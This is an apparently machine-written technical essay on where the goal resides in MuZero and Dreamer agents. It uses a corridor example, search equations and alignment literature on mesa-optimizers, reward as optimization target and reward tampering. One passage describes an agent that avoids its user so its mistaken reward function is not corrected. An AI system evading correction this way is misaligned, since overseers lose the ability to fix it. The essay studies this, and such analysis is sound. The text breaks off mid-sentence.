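# Where the goal sits in MuZero-style tree search and Dreamer-style imagination training

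## Two agents that predict reward and use the prediction differently

MuZero and Dreamer are reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. DeepMind published MuZero in 2019. Dreamer is a line of agents that began the same year and reached its fourth version in 2025. Both learn an internal model of their surroundings that predicts, among other things, the reward at each step. MuZero uses these reward predictions every time it picks an action, by searching through imagined futures. Dreamer uses them only during training, to train a separate network that later picks actions without them.

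This difference makes it harder to say which part of such an agent is its goal. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. This textbook usage describes the problem the whole agent faces and does not identify any one component as the goal. Yet a trained MuZero or Dreamer has several components that carry information about what is worth reaching, and someone can change one of them without changing the others.

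### Reward, return and value

At each step the agent takes an action and gets back a new observation and a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns the present state into an action, or into a probability for each available action. Since a good move may pay off only much later, the quantity to maximize is the return: all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. In Murphy's notation,

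Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A discount below 1 keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. It can also be read as the probability that the task continues after each step. With a discount of 0.97, each step would have a 3% chance of being the last, and the task would last about 33 steps on average.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a particular policy. It depends on both the policy and the rewards, so if either changes, the old value is out of date even though the state is the same.

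Suppose, for example, that an agent starts in the middle of a thirteen-cell corridor, six moves from each end. The episode ends when it enters the leftmost cell, T1, or the rightmost cell, T2. Entering T1 gives a reward of 4, entering T2 gives 2, and every other move gives 0. The discount is 0.97 per move, and the reward comes on the sixth move, so it is discounted five times. Going to T1 is therefore worth 0.97⁵ × 4 = 3.43, and going to T2 is worth 0.97⁵ × 2 = 1.72.

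A well-trained agent therefore goes left, and it should do so from every cell. Even beside T2, where a single move gives a reward of 2, the eleven-move walk back to T1 is worth more, at 0.97¹⁰ × 4 = 2.95.

### World models and their heads

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In its older sense, it means an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions, which an agent can run forward to predict what would follow. More recently, people have also applied it to any internal representation that happens to capture predictive regularities. MuZero and Dreamer have world models in the older sense.

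In both agents, the model works in a latent space. One network compresses what the agent has observed into a list of numbers, the latent state. Another takes a latent state and a possible action and produces the next latent state. The agent can repeat that step to follow an imagined path down the corridor without generating an image of any cell it passes.

Predictions come off the latent state through output networks, or heads. The reward head predicts the immediate reward of a step. The value head predicts the discounted sum of everything after that, and the Dreamer papers call it the critic. A policy head gives the probabilities of actions. Its role differs enough between the two agents to need two names. In MuZero it only proposes actions to the search, so it is a policy prior. In Dreamer it picks the action itself, and the usual name is the actor. (In the first three Dreamers the actor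 and critic are separate networks that take the world model's states as input. In Dreamer 4 they are heads on the same large transformer that makes the predictions.)

Suppose an agent has learned the corridor perfectly. Its reward head outputs 4 for the move into T1, 2 for the move into T2 and 0 for everything else. Its value head outputs 3.43 in the middle cell, rising to 4 in the cell beside T1. Its policy head favours "left" everywhere. All three heads therefore encode T1's superiority, but in different forms. The reward head attaches a number to a single step, the value head's outputs form a slope along the whole corridor, and the policy head favours going left without encoding any amount of reward.

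### Planning while acting, and planning only in training

An agent can use a world model when it needs to choose an action, or beforehand. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as a computation that outputs one action for the current state. The agent runs the model forward from that state, compares the simulated outcomes, acts, and usually discards the comparison before starting again at the next state. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve a stored estimate, typically for many states at once and well before the agent meets them. The agent then uses that estimate to choose its actions. Murphy describes this second method as amortizing the planning into a reactive policy, which means the agent does the planning in advance and needs little computation when it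 acts.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans at decision time by running a Monte Carlo tree search at every time step. The search builds a tree of imagined action sequences from the present latent state. It uses the policy prior to choose which branches to explore, the reward head to score the steps along them, and the value head to estimate the return beyond the point where a branch stops (the leaf value). The agent then picks its real action according to how often the search visited each action at the root. Each search ran 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games.

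MuZero matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, even though AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of each game and MuZero had to work out the rules for itself. MuZero also set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester.

Dreamer does its planning in the background. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented the original version, in which the agent alternates between fitting the world model to past experience, training the actor and critic on trajectories that the model generates, and running the actor in the environment to collect more experience. The second step is imagination training. Each imagined trajectory starts from a state the agent has actually been in and continues for a limited number of steps. The reward head predicts the rewards for those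 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come after the last step.

DreamerV3 does not imagine future steps when it acts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) states that the agent selects actions by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning". The actor still needs the world model's encoder and memory to supply its latent state input at every step, but the agent does not use the reward head or the critic to choose an action.

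The first Dreamer averaged 823 points across 20 control tasks with images as input, against 786 for the best agent without a world model, which needed twenty times as many steps. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which collected diamonds in 0.7% of episodes after learning only from recordings of human play, with no practice in the game itself.

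MuZero is harder than Dreamer to assign to one of the two kinds of planning. Training pushes its policy prior towards the action probabilities produced by its searches, so the results of past planning accumulate in a network much as they do in Dreamer's actor. Alver and Precup count any agent with an online planning component as a decision-time planner, which includes MuZero. It is probably more accurate to describe MuZero as an agent that has a trained policy and checks it by search before each move.

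### A second difference, in how the world models learn

The two big differences between MuZero and Dreamer are when they plan and what their world models learn to predict.

MuZero's model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies. Its latent state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation or correspond to the true state of the environment. If the colour of the corridor walls never affects reward, training doesn't push the model to represent it. Dreamer's world model, through version 3, includes a decoder that reconstructs the agent's inputs from the latent state, so the latent state is trained to encode wall colour even if it doesn't affect reward. The DreamerV3 team blocked different learning signals from shaping the latent state and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on reward and value prediction. In Dreamer 4,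 one network first learns to compress and reconstruct video frames. Its weights are then frozen while a second network learns to predict the compressed frames.

The value heads also learn from different data. MuZero trains its value head on rewards received from the environment, plus the search's estimate of the rewards that follow. Dreamer trains its value head mainly on rewards that its reward head predicted in imagination.

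MuZero and Dreamer differ in several ways, so comparing their performance doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 outscored MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power, but we can't tell from that result alone whether the improvement came from imagination training, reconstruction or something else. Likewise, if a MuZero agent and a Dreamer agent respond differently to a new reward, the cause could be when they plan or what their latent states contain.

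Fortunately the two features can come apart, and researchers have built agents of all four types. The table follows Murphy's classification.

| | Plans while acting | Plans only in training |
|---|---|---|
| **World model reconstructs observations** | PlaNet | Dreamer, versions 1 to 3 |
| **World model does not reconstruct them** | MuZero | DreamingV2 |

PlaNet, Dreamer's direct predecessor, has much the same world model but searches over action sequences at every step, so it is a fairer comparison for Dreamer than MuZero is when assessing what decision-time planning contributes. DreamingV2 is a Dreamer variant that predicts its own future latent states instead of images. *TrojanWorld* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks against such agents, mentions another variant, R2-Dreamer, which also does without image reconstruction.

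### Editing the reward in the corridor

Suppose a MuZero agent and a Dreamer agent have both learned the corridor perfectly. Someone then edits each agent's reward head so that it outputs 1 instead of 4 for the move into T1. Nothing else changes. The corridor still gives a reward of 4 at T1, and the value heads, the policy prior and the actor keep their weights.

Under the edited prediction, going to T1 from the middle cell is worth 0.97⁵ × 1 = 0.86, while going to T2 is still worth 1.72. The order has flipped in every cell. Even in the cell next to T1, where one more step left would bring 1, turning back and walking eleven moves to T2 would be worth 0.97¹⁰ × 2 = 1.47. An agent whose behaviour depended only on predicted reward would turn round wherever it was.

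Which of the two agents turns round, and when?

Whether MuZero responds to the edit on its next move could depend on how many moves away from T1 the agent is and how deep and wide it searches. The search uses the edited reward only on imagined paths that reach T1. A path that stops earlier ends in a leaf value, and the value head learned its estimates when the reward at T1 was 4. The policy prior also still weights the search toward "left". The claim that Dreamer never responds to the edit needs checking too.

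For Dreamer, the result depends largely on whether the agent is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change while it acts. If imagination training continues, the edited reward enters the imagined returns, and the actor can learn from it. But if the world model also keeps learning, every real visit to T1 supplies a reward of 4 and pulls the edited head back towards its old output. The result would then depend on whether the actor or the world model learns faster.

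## What would make a component the agent's goal

If the MuZero agent in the corridor turned round after the edit, we could say that someone had given it a new goal. We could also say that it was still after reward and now had a false estimate of where the reward was. Both descriptions fit the same walk to T2. Choosing between them takes some account of what makes a component a goal, and people who write about reinforcement learning have used at least four:

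1. The comparison criterion: the goal is the quantity that the agent compares when it chooses an action.
2. The redirection criterion: the goal is whatever would redirect the agent's behaviour if someone changed it.
3. The selection criterion: the goal is what training selected for.
4. The prediction criterion: the goal is whichever objective best predicts what the agent does, wherever in the agent it sits, if it sits anywhere.

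### What the agent compares

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies the comparison criterion to agents that plan. When such an agent imagines a future, it usually can't find out from the environment how much reward that future would bring, so it uses a learned value function to rate it. Byrnes concludes that the agent is trying to bring about futures that its value function rates highly, which may or may not be the ones with the most reward. AlphaZero, for example, rates imagined positions with a learned value network, except in the rare cases where the game is about to end. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) credits Byrnes with noticing that even experts talk loosely as if these agents planned to maximize future reward.

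One answer is that the distinction makes no practical difference, because with enough training the value function will match the reward. Byrnes replies that this depends on the environment, and that the two may never match if the environment keeps changing, offers too many actions to try, or has mistakes that can't be undone. The corridor has none of these features, which is why a well-trained value head is exactly right there.

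The criterion can pick out more than one component. A participant in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, chose moves by an average value plus an exploration bonus. The average combined a learned estimate with the results of simulated games played to the end. MuZero's search likewise uses both the reward head and the value head.

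Dreamer raises a harder problem because its actor picks actions without comparing outcomes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the search for a shape that would work. By this standard MuZero has a goal, while a frozen Dreamer that walks to T1 from every cell may have a purpose but no goal. People will disagree about whether that is the right verdict or a sign that the standard is too narrow.

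The verdict would change if the actor had learned to search inside its own layers. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and use a toy model to show when training would favour one. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of different situations that each need their own policy, and let x be the optimization the network does for itself while acting. Producing a network that can do x uses up f(x) of the training. Training then spreads what is left over the N situations, and the network adds x in each, so the best amount of internal search is

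x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x)) / N + x].

When the number of situations, N, is small, storing good responses directly works well. As N grows, each situation gets a smaller share of the training, and searching for a response when it is needed becomes worthwhile. A hand-written search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, may remove much of this benefit because the networks no longer have to do the searching. If so, a hidden search would be more useful in Dreamer's actor than in MuZero's networks. Finding out whether one exists requires inspecting the networks.

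Knowing an agent's reward function isn't enough to predict what it will do, even if the agent explicitly compares futures by reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study agents whose reward function is a program that the agent or a user can alter. In one design, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at time k judges every simulated future by the reward function it has at that moment. If Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is the setting of the reward function at that step, the agent maximizes Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ). It therefore can't raise its score merely by switching later to a function that gives higher rewards.

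Their example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user's square, where it is corrected. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function to reward both, then collects both. An agent of Schmidhuber's type that foresees how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent of the same type that plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user. Its reward function gets corrected, and it gathers diamonds.

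These last two agents evaluate futures with the same function and differ only in how they predict their own later choices. MuZero is probably closer to the one that gathers diamonds, because its search applies its current reward head along the whole imagined path and its world model doesn't represent changes to its own weights.

### What redirects the agent

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe. Both may currently be behaving optimally, so a definition based only on actual behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent.

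Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to find out, it will switch to left.

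The mouse would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually went the wrong way, but a certain kind of ice isn't its goal. To separate ends from means, Kenton and colleagues cut the links from the variable being tested to whatever it affects. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, changes to the ice stop affecting its choice. Getting the cheese passes the test because its influence on the choice doesn't depend on any further effects.

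Under the redirection criterion, a quantity and the component carrying it count as an agent's effective objective if changing that quantity would redirect the agent's behaviour in the matching way. Scrambling the actor's weights would also change where a Dreamer agent walks, but it wouldn't reliably send the agent to whichever end had become better. A reward edit like the one in the corridor tests for the matching kind of change.

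Kenton and colleagues also analyse an actor and a critic in a task that lasts one step, a simplified relative of Dreamer. The critic outputs a predicted reward for each action, Q. The actor picks an action A, which leads to a state S and a real reward R. They give the two parts different utilities:

- The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's prediction for the action taken.
- The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the real reward.

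If the environment changes so that a different action leads to the best state, the actor's best choice stays the same unless the critic's predictions change too. The actor therefore pursues the critic's output, and the critic pursues accuracy. Only the pair as a whole pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues presented the pair as a single reward-maximizing agent in a coarser description of the same system. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that this coarser description is a valid abstraction of the one-step case.

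Which variable counts as the utility depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model omits the real utility, whatever feeds into it is labelled the utility instead. For example, if a modeller includes Dreamer's actor and critic but leaves out the environment, the goal will be the critic's output, whereas if they treat the whole training system as one unit, it will be the environment's reward.

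### Frozen agents and learning agents

"Agent" can mean either a trained network with fixed weights or that network together with the process that keeps training it. The forum essay *Two notions of a goal* notes that after training stops, an agent only optimizes its actions, whereas a continual learner also keeps learning as it acts.

Under the redirection criterion, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner similarly recommends calling the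 trained network a "policy", because calling it an "agent" assumes the conclusion.

For Dreamer, the answer depends on which parts are still learning. The table shows the results of applying the criterion to the corridor, assuming any training continues long enough to take effect.

| What keeps learning | Someone edits the reward head from 4 to 1 at T1 | The environment's reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1 |
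|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen agent) | Keeps going to T1 | Keeps going to T1 |
| Actor and critic, from imagined trajectories only | Learns to go to T2 | Keeps going to T1 |
| Actor, critic and world model | May go to T2 until training restores the head to 4 | Learns to go to T2 |

Dreamer's effective objective is in its reward head only when the actor and critic learn while the world model stays fixed, because their training then depends on what the head predicts. If the world model learns too, the objective is the environment's reward, which the head learns to predict. In the frozen agent, the objective is inside the actor, if it is anywhere.

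But a network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example in which only the left of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if the rewards swap after training stops, it keeps pulling that lever. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn a more general strategy if it also receives the history of its rewards. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no change to its weights. A frozen Dreamer might do the same if its latent state recorded past rewards and its training had included such swaps. Kenton and colleagues allow for such exceptions, since they say only that frozen policies are not, in general, agents.

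Psychologists draw a similar line between goal-directed behaviour and habit, and test for it in animals by making a familiar reward less attractive.

### What training selected for

The selection criterion comes closest to the textbook view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the "reward hypothesis" among the field's dogmas. This hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing a reward signal. The best argument for looking to training is that it explains the agent's behavior. Dreamer's actor goes left in the corridor because going left brought higher imagined returns during training, and that is still the explanation after training stops.

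Turner objects that selecting for X doesn't always produce something that pursues X. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't try to maximize it. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever reliably comes with it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that pursue reward, agents that go to the goal and agents that go to red things. In the corridor, it favours "go left" as much as "get the larger reward".

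In Turner's account, reward updates the network in ways that make certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it less natural to assume that a trained agent wants reward.

Turner's essay uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward of 4 without reaching T1 than reach T1 without the reward. A later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, stresses that the earlier one was about the reward signal itself. An agent whose goal was reaching T1 would therefore be compatible with Turner's argument.

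A note that Turner added in 2023 also limits the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy from the rewards it has received without using a world model, so it does not cover MuZero or Dreamer. Turner thinks the main lessons carry over to such agents, but that the set-up will affect which values they acquire. Turner also accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with unlimited computation, is explicitly a reward maximizer, but does not extend that verdict to AlphaZero. The recurrent network with the two levers is another difficulty for the argument, because it shows that a model-free method can produce a network that tracks reward for itself.

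The convergence theorems of reinforcement learning are not enough to support the selection criterion. They guarantee an optimal policy only under certain conditions, and Turner argues that these conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The conditions can hold in a thirteen-cell corridor, but there the theorems guarantee only that the policy goes to T1 while the rewards stay as they are. They leave open whether it would go somewhere else if the rewards changed.

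The forum essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* applies the selection argument to Dreamer, pointing out that researchers also select, by keeping the training methods that score well. Its author guesses that, in a cheese-finding maze, a Dreamer-trained policy would look more like a reward maximizer than policies from a study whose researchers only needed something good enough to examine. In the comments, Turner doubts that this extra pressure is enough to produce policies that care about reward. Neither offers an experiment, so the guess is mainly useful as a prediction to test.

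### What best predicts behaviour

The prediction criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats something as pursuing an objective if doing so helps you understand what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this approach to groups. People say that a company wants something without supposing that any one employee holds that want, and the description can still predict well what the company will do. Likewise, a reward-maximizing description can fit an actor and critic together even though it fits neither alone.

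The approach can be tested, because its predictions can fail. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Under two voting rules, this cut the prediction error by 95% and 89% compared with assuming that nothing would change. Under a third rule, which let one random citizen decide for the country, it increased the error by 9%. Whether a country counts as an agent with a goal therefore depends on its voting rule.

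The main difficulty is that too many objectives can fit the same behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything maximizes a constant utility, which rates every outcome as equally good. Hubinger and colleagues define a "behavioral objective" as the objective someone could recover from perfect observation of behaviour, and concede that a bottle cap arguably has one, namely behaving like a bottle cap.

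The problem also affects sensible objectives. In the corridor, an agent that maximizes discounted reward goes left from every cell as long as the reward at T1 is more than about 1.36 times the reward at T2. The cell beside T2 sets this threshold, because discounting over the walk from there to T1 multiplies T1's reward by 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. Rewards of 4 and 2 therefore predict the same behaviour as rewards of 100 and 1, and so does a simple preference for moving left.

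*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, another forum essay, discusses two noughts-and-crosses players that make identical moves. One uses the rules to search ahead for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table. The prediction criterion doesn't distinguish them in ordinary play. If someone changed what counted as winning, the searcher could adapt at once, but the player using the table would keep making the old moves. An observer has to change something to distinguish them by behaviour, so the redirection criterion is needed.

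### Why an accurate reward head may be only a belief

A perfect prediction of reward doesn't by itself favour any action. Suppose someone attached the corridor's reward head, with its correct outputs of 4, 2 and 0, to a search that picked the lowest total. The head would be just as accurate as before, but the agent would pace up and down forever, since reaching either end would raise its total above zero. A normal agent goes to T1 because the search, or the actor's training, favours higher predictions over lower ones.

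The head also resembles a belief in how it learns. When its prediction for T1 is wrong, training changes the prediction to fit the reward. Hubinger and colleagues consider a system that combines a hand-written search with a model trained directly to predict reward, which is close to MuZero's design. They argue that training would push such a model towards accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would have led to good behaviour. This would give the designers more control over what the search optimises for than if the network had learned its own objective.

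They add that a reward head's accuracy in training doesn't determine its predictions elsewhere. If T1 had always been a red cell at the left end, a reward head that predicted 4 for red cells and one that predicted 4 for the left end would have made the same predictions. Their predictions would differ if someone painted T2 red and T1 grey.

The same output can be a belief in one process and a goal in another. In the one-step example from Kenton and colleagues, the critic learns to make its prediction Y accurate, while the actor learns to make Y large. Similarly, training fits MuZero's reward head to the rewards received, and the search then looks for actions that lead to high predictions. The reward function in Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, defines the agent's reward, so it can't be wrong about it.

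This is why a successful reward edit is ambiguous. A mouse that learns its cheese has moved will go to the new place, but it wants cheese as much as before. If MuZero turns round when its reward head's output for T1 is edited from 4 to 1, the edit may likewise have changed only its information about T1. What happens afterwards helps to show whether the edit changed a belief or a goal. If MuZero is still learning, training corrects the edited output like any other mistaken estimate. If it is frozen, the search keeps using the 1 however often the environment gives a reward of 4, so the edited head works much more like a goal than a belief.

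## What MuZero's search reads when it picks an action

In a frozen MuZero, an edited reward can change behaviour only through the search, which combines it with the value head's output and the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the full search equations, which are simple enough that we can work out how much the reward, value and prior each contribute to a move.

### One simulation at a time

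Each simulation moves down the tree from the root (the current latent state), adds one node at the bottom and passes a number back up. For every imagined action from a node, the search stores four things: the number of simulations that have taken it (n), the average return from those simulations (Q), the reward head's prediction for that step (r), and the action's probability under the policy prior (P).

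On the way down, the simulation takes the action with the highest score under a formula called the pUCT rule:

score(a) = Q̄(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

N is the total number of visits to the node's actions. The first term is larger for actions that have led to higher returns so far. The second is an exploration bonus, largest for actions with a high prior probability and few visits. The multiplier c starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

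The bar over Q means that the search has rescaled the average return to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Atari scores run from a few points in one game to hundreds of thousands in another, and the rescaling lets the same formula work for all of them. Multiplying every return by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, therefore doesn't change the search.

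The simulation eventually takes an action that no earlier simulation has tried from that node. The world model then computes the next latent state. The reward head predicts the reward for this last step, the value head predicts the leaf value, and the policy prior gives probabilities for the next actions. The search stores these outputs, so later simulations that follow the same path reuse the reward.

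If the path is now l steps long, its return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡvₗ

Every r comes from the reward head, and the v at the end comes from the value head. The search then updates the average for each action along the path. The root action's new average is (n × Q + G) / (n + 1), and its visit count goes up by one. The search updates later actions the same way, counting each one's return from where that action starts.

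When the simulations run out, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to n(a)^(1/T), where n(a) is the action's visit count at the root and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. It doesn't use the averages at the root for this choice. Suppose "left" has 40 visits and "right" has 10. At T = 1, the setting early in Atari training, the agent goes left 80% of the time. At T = 0.25, the final setting, it goes left 99.6% of the time.

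| Stage | Reward head | Value head | Policy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a path down the tree | Affects Q̄ | Affects Q̄ | Sets the size of the exploration bonus |
| Adding a node | Predicts the reward of the new step | Estimates the return beyond it | Gives probabilities for the next actions |
| Passing a return back up | Supplies every r | Supplies the v at the end | Plays no part |
| Picking the real action | Only through the visit counts | Only through the visit counts | Only through the visit counts |

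### The reward head's share of a return

The longer the path, the more of its return comes from the reward head. If an environment gave the same reward at every step forever, the first l steps would supply a fraction 1 − γˡ of the total discounted return, and the leaf value would supply the rest. MuZero's discount in Atari is 0.997, so predicted rewards would supply about 1.5% of the return on a path of 5 steps, and the leaf value 98.5%. Predicted rewards would supply about 14% at 50 steps, the longest path a search of 50 simulations can reach, and half at 231 steps.

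Typical searches are closer to the low end. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary MuZero on 26 Atari games as a baseline for an agent that can plan several actions as one unit. With 50 simulations per search, the deepest path in each of the baseline's trees averaged 14.5 steps. A path of that length takes about 4% of its return from the reward head, and many paths in a tree are shorter.

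These percentages depend on the reward being constant. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, as in the corridor, the reward head supplies all of a path's estimated return once the path reaches the end, and none of it before then.

Predicted rewards can decide a move even when they make up a small share of the return, because the search compares actions with one another. If two moves in Ms. Pacman lead to equally good positions but one picks up a pellet, the leaf values are equal and the whole difference comes from the reward head. The leaf value matters most when actions differ mainly in their long-run consequences.

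The share of the return that comes from predicted rewards also depends on the size of an edit. Multiplying the reward head's outputs by 100 without changing the value head would bring that share to about 60% on a five-step path with a constant reward. A large enough edit can therefore dominate even a shallow search, if the search reaches a step where the edit applies.

### Board games

Go, chess and shogi give no reward until the game ends. MuZero treats the result as a single reward of 1, 0 or −1 on the last move and doesn't discount it. In his blog post *MuZero Intuition* (2020), Schrittwieser, the MuZero paper's first author, says that such games "can be modeled purely through value estimates".

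The paper also leaves out the reward-prediction loss for board games, so nothing trains the reward head to recognise a win. When AlphaZero's search reached a finished game, it used the true result from its simulator, but MuZero's search uses the value head's output even there. MuZero's search can also continue past the end of the game. Training treats a finished position as one that never changes, so the value head should keep giving the same output.

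The published pseudocode, which ipsec reproduces on GitHub in *MuZero pseudocode*, differs on this point. Its selection and backup steps add a predicted reward in every game, including board games, and its training step also includes a reward loss for them. The reward target for the last move is the game's result, and the value target for every step after the game ends is 0. An agent built from this outline would learn to predict a win with its reward head at the final move and with its value head at every earlier position.

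*Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) is DeepMind's outline of a later version that handles games of chance, and it has the same selection and backup lines. The lines are probably the same because a single program was written to serve every kind of game. The MuZero paper is the better guide to the agents that produced the published chess and Go results, because both its text and its summary of the equations leave out the reward loss.

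The two versions differ only for paths that reach the end of a game. On all other paths, an accurate reward head outputs 0 at every step, so the return is the leaf value (with its sign reversed where the opponent is to move). A MuZero agent choosing an opening move in chess therefore compares outputs of its value head. To make it play to lose, someone would have to change the value head, for example by reversing the sign of its output. As the paper describes it, the agent has no trained reward prediction to edit.

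### The edited corridor

The corridor has no intermediate rewards either, but here the reward head has learned to predict the reward at each end. Suppose the agent is in the middle cell after the edit that lowered the predicted reward at T1 from 4 to 1.

The edit doesn't change the result of a search that looks three moves ahead. Three moves to the left end at a cell three moves short of T1, where the value head still outputs 0.97² × 4 = 3.76. The predicted rewards on the way are all 0, so the path returns 0.97³ × 3.76 = 3.43, the same as before the edit. In a well-trained agent, the total doesn't depend on where a path stops, because the value head estimates the rewards beyond that point. After the edit, a path that reaches T1 no longer gives the same total as one that stops short of it.

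A path that reaches T1 returns only 0.86, but by then the search has already collected several higher returns. Each simulation adds one node, so the first simulation to the left stops after one cell, the second after two, and so on. If the policy prior keeps sending simulations left, the first five each return 3.43, and the sixth enters T1.

Q is an average, so those five old returns continue to count. Ignoring the exploration bonus, suppose the search already has the correct estimate of 1.72 for going right. After k further simulations have entered T1, the average for going left is

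(5 × 3.43 + k × 0.86) / (5 + k)

This equals 1.72 when k is 10 and 1.66 when k is 11. Sixteen simulations must therefore go left before T2 looks better. The agent chooses by visit counts, so "right" then needs at least seventeen visits to become the more likely choice, for a total of 33 simulations. With 50 simulations the agent can reach that point, but with 30 it would still favour going left.

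This calculation gives T2 its correct value from the start, which a real search couldn't do. A simulation that steps one cell to the right and stops there returns 0.97⁷ × 4 = 3.23, because the value head's estimate for that cell is based on the agent turning back and collecting 4 at T1. The average for going left falls to 3.01 after the first visit to T1. The agent could therefore step right much sooner than in this calculation, but it would do so because of T1's old reward, not the reward at T2.

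A simpler search could try every sequence of d moves and pick the one with the highest return. If d is small, entering T1 for a reward of 1 looks worse than stopping just outside, where the value head still outputs 4. The agent would walk left from the middle and then pace near T1 without ever entering. Going to T2 looks best from the middle only when d reaches 28, because discounting has by then reduced the return for waiting near T1 to 1.65, just below the 1.72 for T2.

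MuZero's search averages returns and doesn't try every sequence, so its numbers won't match these exactly. But the example shows that editing the reward head can change behaviour without producing the behaviour the new rewards favour. After the edit, a frozen MuZero might go to T1 as before, hover near T1, or go to T2, and only going to T2 fits the edited rewards. If someone also replaced the value head's outputs with the correct values for the new rewards, even a search one move deep would rate going right (1.72) above going left (1.62).

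### Where the leaf values come from

If the value head had learned its outputs from the reward head, the reward head might still be the better candidate for the goal. But MuZero's value head learns mainly from other sources. For a state the agent has actually visited, training pushes the value head's output towards the target

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Each u is a real reward, and ν is the search value n steps later, which is the average return the search found from that point. In Atari, n is 10. In board games, the target is the result of the game.

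The reward head therefore affects the target only through ν. In the corridor, with the same n of 10, it rarely affects the target at all. An agent walking to T1 arrives within ten moves from every cell except the one beside T2, so almost every target consists only of real rewards. If the value head kept training on such walks, it would keep learning that T1 is worth 4, no matter how someone had changed the reward head.

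In a long task, the indirect route through ν can matter more. Suppose that the environment always gives one constant reward, that someone holds the reward head at a different constant, and that every search path is ten steps long. Each target then contains ten steps of real reward, ten steps of predicted reward and a leaf value for the rest. That leaf value comes from the value head, which has itself been learning from such targets. If O is the total return implied by the observed rewards and R the total implied by the reward head, the value head settles at

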